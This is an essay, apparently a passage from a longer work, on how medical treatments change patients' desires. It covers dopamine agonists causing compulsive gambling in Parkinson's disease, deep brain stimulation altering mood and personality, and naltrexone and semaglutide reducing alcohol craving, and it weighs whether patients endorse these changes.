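Doctors have changed what thousands of patients want, often by accident while treating something else. They have also done it on purpose, by giving drugs to people who wanted to drink less.

### Gambling as a side effect

The shortage of dopamine in Parkinson's disease makes people move slowly and stiffly. Levodopa helps because the brain turns it into dopamine. *Dopamine agonists*, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, act directly on dopamine receptors. In some patients these drugs cause *impulse-control disorders*, in which a person can't stop gambling, shopping, eating or seeking sex. In 2005, M. Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described 11 patients who gambled compulsively, all taking an agonist. Seven had begun gambling within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose.

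Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. MDedge, reporting an early presentation of the results, gives these rates:

| Current disorder | On an agonist | Not on an agonist |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
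| Any of these | 17% | 7% |

According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a manufacturer supported the study, so the researchers were probably not biased toward blaming the drugs. Doctors tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who may be more impulsive anyway, but the difference remained after Weintraub's team adjusted for age. The disease alone does not seem to explain the disorders either. In a 2013 study, Weintraub and other colleagues found some impulsive symptoms in about a fifth of newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any medication, and in about a fifth of healthy people.

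Newer surveys have found fairly similar rates. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied 470 patients in Luxembourg and found these disorders in 15.4 percent of those taking agonists and 6.9 percent of those not taking them. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* reports a rate of 12.7 percent among 613 patients and 1.6 percent among people without the disease. The risk rose with the dose of agonist. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found a rate of about 45 percent, but it relied on patients' own reports and also counted overuse of medication and excessive absorption in hobbies.

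These figures mostly describe one moment, and a patient who is well today may start gambling next year. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 French patients for up to five years. They estimated that about half of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop a disorder within five years, compared with about 12 percent of those who never had.

Patients agreed to take an agonist so that they could move, and presumably hardly any wanted the gambling that came with it. But doctors define a disorder as something that causes distress or harm, so studies of disorders leave out people who were pleased with their new interests. Anette Schrag and Michael Trimble (2001) described a man who started writing poetry after beginning treatment for Parkinson's disease, and later published it. He hadn't asked for that change either, but he may well have endorsed it afterwards.

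### What happens when patients stop the drug

The urges usually fade after patients stop taking the agonist or cut the dose substantially. Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues (2008) followed up with 15 patients about two and a half years after finding that they had an impulse-control disorder. Twelve had stopped the drug or cut the dose substantially. All twelve said they had improved, and ten no longer met the criteria for a disorder. The study was small and had no comparison group, and a patient who has lost the family savings has reasons to tell a researcher that the gambling has stopped, even if it hasn't. Still, Corvol's larger study also found that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists.

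Stopping an agonist can be miserable, though. *Rasagiline Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease* lists anxiety, panic attacks, depression, pain and drug cravings among the symptoms of agonist withdrawal, and levodopa doesn't relieve them. Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg (2010) saw this syndrome in five of 26 patients who came off an agonist. All five had had an impulse-control disorder. The original illness may also get worse. In *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil*, Lu, Xun and Wang report that a gambler's tremor and unsteady walk returned when he stopped the agonist, and that his doctors had to control them with other drugs.

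*Parkinson's Disease*, a review from August 2026, notes that some patients resist giving up the agonist. Their resistance is hard to interpret because they may enjoy the casino, crave the drug, or fear being unable to walk. Only enjoying the casino would count as approval of the new desire, and the surveys don't show how common that is because they counted symptoms.

### The man who wanted to be a little happier

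In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes in the brain and connects them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest. In the 1960s, Heath gave one of his patients a set of buttons to control the stimulation, but today a doctor usually chooses the settings.

In *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins (2012) consider who should decide how good a patient feels. Their example is a 33-year-old German man whose severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had been considerably relieved by electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes how Synofzik, a neurologist, reset the man's stimulator after a battery change. At each voltage, Synofzik asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety out of 10.

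| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal and drained the battery less. The next day he said he felt fine but needed to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks, and asked for a higher setting. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that moods should be free to rise and fall with events. The man gave in. After a while he stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

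His request is better evidence than a grass counter's approval, because he made it in an ordinary mood after trying both settings. He also wanted something that most people want. But he had spent only a short time at 4 volts, in a clinic, with nothing to do except describe how he felt. We can't tell from his ratings how he would have treated his friends after a month at that setting, or whether 4 volts would still have been enough.

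Synofzik and colleagues find no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make healthy people happier, but they raise practical ones. The operation is expensive and can cause severe harm, nobody has shown that it would benefit healthy people, and a small change in the settings can turn a good mood into mania. They also remark that patients don't get to set their own pacemakers. Frank answers that few people understand heart rhythms, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. Most people are, most of the time, but some of the patients below had no idea that their mood had become abnormal.

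In *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, Schermer (2011) retells a Dutch case that the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described to a newspaper. Stimulation had not reduced a young woman's compulsions, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she begged Denys to leave it there. He refused, telling her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, and switched the device off.

Schermer doubts that Denys's reason is good enough, since medicine's goals include quality of life and doctors already prescribe drugs for stage fright. But she thinks it unlikely, though possible, that the woman's life had really improved, and she worries about the autonomy of a request made under stimulation. The woman surely wanted to feel well before she had the electrode. But the stimulation may have produced her judgement that this setting was worth keeping while her compulsions continued. Denys could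 have tested that by switching the stimulation off and asking her again some time later.

### Mania with movement, or sanity in bed

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man who had received stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease for three years when it made him manic. He became grandiose and chaotic and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors changed the settings, his judgement returned, but he couldn't get out of bed. They found no setting that let him both think soundly and get up.

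The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a nearly useless body, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors considered him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose the psychiatric ward, and they turned the stimulation back on and, as he wished, had him legally committed.

He had already lived in both states, so he chose with more information than almost anyone who has endorsed a change to their own mind. He wanted to be able to move, and he accepted the mania that came with it. Anything he said in favour of the arrangement afterwards would count for little, because the stimulation had again taken away his competence. In principle his doctors could reverse the choice by changing the settings, whereas the grass counter's surgeon could not undo the operation. But he could no longer competently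 ask them to, so they would have to turn the stimulation down from time to time and ask him again while he was unable to get up.

Turning off the stimulation doesn't always reverse the change, either. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient with no history of bipolar disorder who stayed manic long after the current had stopped. More often, mood changes with the voltage. In *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 28-year-old man became elated and hypersexual under stimulation. His symptoms were worse at 3 volts or more, and he returned to his usual self at 1 volt.

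Returning to the Dutch case years later, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, note that divorce and bereavement also force people to revise their idea of who they are. They think we should ask whether patients find such a change disruptive or liberating. This is worth asking, but patients can't always answer it. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's disease who moved much better after surgery and had no complaints. Only their families noticed that they had become hypomanic, so interviewing the patients alone would have missed the problem. Changing the stimulation settings ended the hypomania.

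### Patients who felt more like themselves

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually want to be rid of their compulsions, so stimulation that works satisfies a second-order desire they already have. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 of these patients and published the results in 2015. *Becoming more oneself?*, published in 2017, focused on changes in personality. Besides losing symptoms, the patients said they trusted themselves and the world more and could do things without first thinking them over, and some felt they were becoming more themselves.

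*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* offers the explanation that people can act more in line with their own desires once their unwanted thoughts quieten down. A personality change that would be a side effect in someone treated for a tremor may therefore be part of recovery from obsessive compulsive disorder. People with severe depression who were interviewed for *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* wanted their earlier selves back, though it would be surprising if decades of depression had left anyone unchanged.

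These patients endorsed the aim beforehand, and many endorsed the result. But de Haan's interviewees were all still receiving stimulation, so the sample excluded anyone who had given it up. They also had to recall what they were like before, and a person who feels well may remember her illness as foreign to her. A patient who says "I am myself again" may have discovered something about herself, or may mean that her life is better. Interviews can show which changes patients notice and care about, but with 18 people and no comparison group, they can't establish how common a change is or how much of it the stimulation caused.

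Deep brain stimulation sometimes gives patients a new taste as well as relieving their symptoms. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (2014), by Mariska Mantione and colleagues, describes a 60-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. He had liked the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and Dutch songs. Some months into the treatment he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, and from then on he listened to almost nothing else. He hadn't asked for the new taste, but he enjoyed it thoroughly. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he drifted back to his old records. This is only one case, and his taste might have changed without stimulation, but the return of his old taste when the battery failed makes a coincidence less likely. Few of us would think he had been harmed, since he lost nothing that he still wanted.

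Patients may also hope for more than they get. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered stimulation for depression, told Frank about a woman with a past alcohol problem who went home after the operation and waited to feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that this would not happen. In her view, the treatment lifts a patient from minus 10 to 0, and the patient decides what she wants to do from there.

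### How often stimulation changes a personality

Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen (2018) argued that their own field had inflated a bubble of claims about deep brain stimulation. After screening more than 1,500 articles, they found a growing number of philosophical papers about how it alters personality, identity and autonomy, but very few first-hand studies of whether it does. Writers kept citing the same few striking cases. The Dutch patient is one of them, so it would be a mistake to infer from his case that people with electrodes typically lose their judgement.

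Critics replied that, besides the shortage of evidence, the effects of stimulation are hard to separate from those of the disease and its drugs. According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, Parkinson's disease itself damages brain regions involved in motivation, inhibition and judgement, and its drugs have effects of their own. So a man who grows impulsive after surgery might have done so without it. This supports Gilbert's demand for better studies. But while comparing patients before and after surgery could suggest an effect that stimulation didn't have, it could just as easily hide a real one, for instance if the operation allowed a patient to stop taking a dopamine agonist.

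*Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* gives three reasons to expect some change. The circuits for movement lie next to circuits for emotion and thought, people may find it hard to live with a machine in their head, and a person who can suddenly move again may change jobs or relationships. Only the first reason involves the current acting directly on motivation. In interviews that Michael Schüpbach and colleagues published in 2006, 17 of 24 couples were in marital difficulty after a successful operation. The electrode may have changed what some of those patients wanted, while others may have wanted a different life for years but been too ill to act on it.

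Researchers also define "personality" differently. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* compares a definition limited to lasting traits with one that includes even movement and sensation, under which anyone whose tremor stops has had a change of personality. An October 2025 review, *Deep Brain Stimulation*, still finds no definition that everyone accepts, although candidates for surgery often worry that their personality will change.

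In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives reported changes such as impulsiveness, euphoria, selfishness or new tearfulness at films. Some changes passed within months and others stayed. It seems that lasting changes in motivation happen, but nobody knows reliably how often. Gilbert and his colleagues themselves say that these changes remain a serious ethical concern.

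### Drugs for people who want to drink less

Naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, comes closer to the violinist's targeted rewiring because patients take it to reach a goal they already have. Joseph Volpicelli and colleagues (1992) gave either naltrexone or a placebo to 70 men in treatment for alcohol dependence. Over 12 weeks, 23 percent of the men on naltrexone relapsed, compared with 54 percent of those on the placebo. Patients who drank while taking naltrexone tended to report less of a high than usual, which fits the evidence that opioids contribute to liking.

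The average benefit is smaller than that first trial suggested. Melissa McPheeters and colleagues (2023) pooled many trials and estimated that about 11 people must take naltrexone for one of them to avoid a return to heavy drinking. The effect of the tablets is easy to reverse, since a patient who wants to enjoy a drink can skip the pill. This lets her change her mind, but it also means that the craving she wanted help with can lead her to skip it.

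Semaglutide, the weight-loss drug, may work more directly on craving. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 people weekly injections of either a low dose or a placebo. Before and after about two months of treatment, participants sat in a laboratory with their favourite drink. They could earn money by delaying the first sip for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked.

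Those on semaglutide drank less in the second session, with a medium to large effect, but only 25 people supplied complete data, partly because some chose not to drink at all. The drug made no clear difference to whether people drank or how long they waited to start. At home, it reduced weekly craving and the number of drinks on days when people drank, but not the number of drinking days. The difference in average drinks per day, which the team had registered in advance as one of its main measures of drinking at home, could easily have been chance.

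The trial also excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to cut down. The participants consented to the drug but had not declared any wish to want alcohol less. Their craving still fell, and so did smoking among the 13 smokers. We can't tell from the measurements whether they were glad of it.

Later trials tested people who did want to change. In Denmark, Mette Kruse Klausen and colleagues (2026) gave 108 people with obesity who were seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder either a full dose of semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks. HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) reports that the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with the drug and 26.4 with the placebo. According to Outlook Business' *A Weight-Loss Shot for Alcohol Addiction?*, people began with about 17 heavy drinking days a month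 and ended with about five on semaglutide and nine on the placebo.

So most of the improvement would probably have happened without the drug, among people who had already decided to drink less. Semaglutide seems to have added about four better days a month. HealthDay's *Ozempic Can Curb Cravings in Alcohol Use Disorder, Landmark Trial Finds* (2026) reports that 88 of the 108 participants completed the trial. Participants may have guessed which injection they were getting when they lost their appetite, and people can easily understate their drinking in a diary.

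Another trial in people seeking treatment had less clear results. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the trial missed its main target because participants drank as often as before. They did have fewer heavy drinking days and fewer problems with alcohol. Hendershot's volunteers similarly drank less at a sitting but on just as many days. If that pattern is real, the drug may do more to reduce the desire to keep drinking than the desire to start.

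Drop-outs were a problem in an older trial of a related drug, exenatide. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* reports that only 58 of the 127 patients finished, and that overall the drug did no better than a placebo. Brain scans did show a weaker response to pictures of alcohol in the ventral striatum and the septal area, according to *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, but this was evidently not enough to make patients drink less.

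The Danish researchers did not follow patients after the injections ended, so it is unclear whether the old craving comes back. It probably does, since people in a follow-up of one large obesity trial regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping semaglutide. A patient who wants to keep wanting less alcohol may have to keep taking the drug, and can reconsider each time she renews the prescription.

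### Whether other pleasures were dulled

Naltrexone makes alcohol less rewarding, and it might do the same to food, sex or music. Adiel Mallik and colleagues (2017) found that it weakened people's emotional responses to their favourite songs, but they tested only 15 students. Charles O'Brien and colleagues (2011) surveyed 74 patients who had taken long-acting naltrexone, and those patients rated drinking as less pleasant than sex, exercise and other everyday activities. The survey shows that the other pleasures survived, but without a placebo group it can't show whether they had faded a little. Patients who found life flat may also have stopped taking the drug long before the survey.

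Hendershot and colleagues found no effect of semaglutide on depression scores. Thomas Wadden and colleagues (2024) examined several obesity trials with over 3,000 participants and found slightly fewer depressive symptoms in those on the drug than in those on a placebo. But the trials excluded people with serious mental illness, and only one of the questionnaire's nine questions is about loss of interest or pleasure. Someone who still enjoyed most things but no longer looked forward to meals, or felt less desire for her husband, could easily have the same score as before.

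To detect such a change, researchers would have to ask about particular pleasures before, during and after treatment, and compare the answers with those of a placebo group. Ideally, they would also ask the husband.
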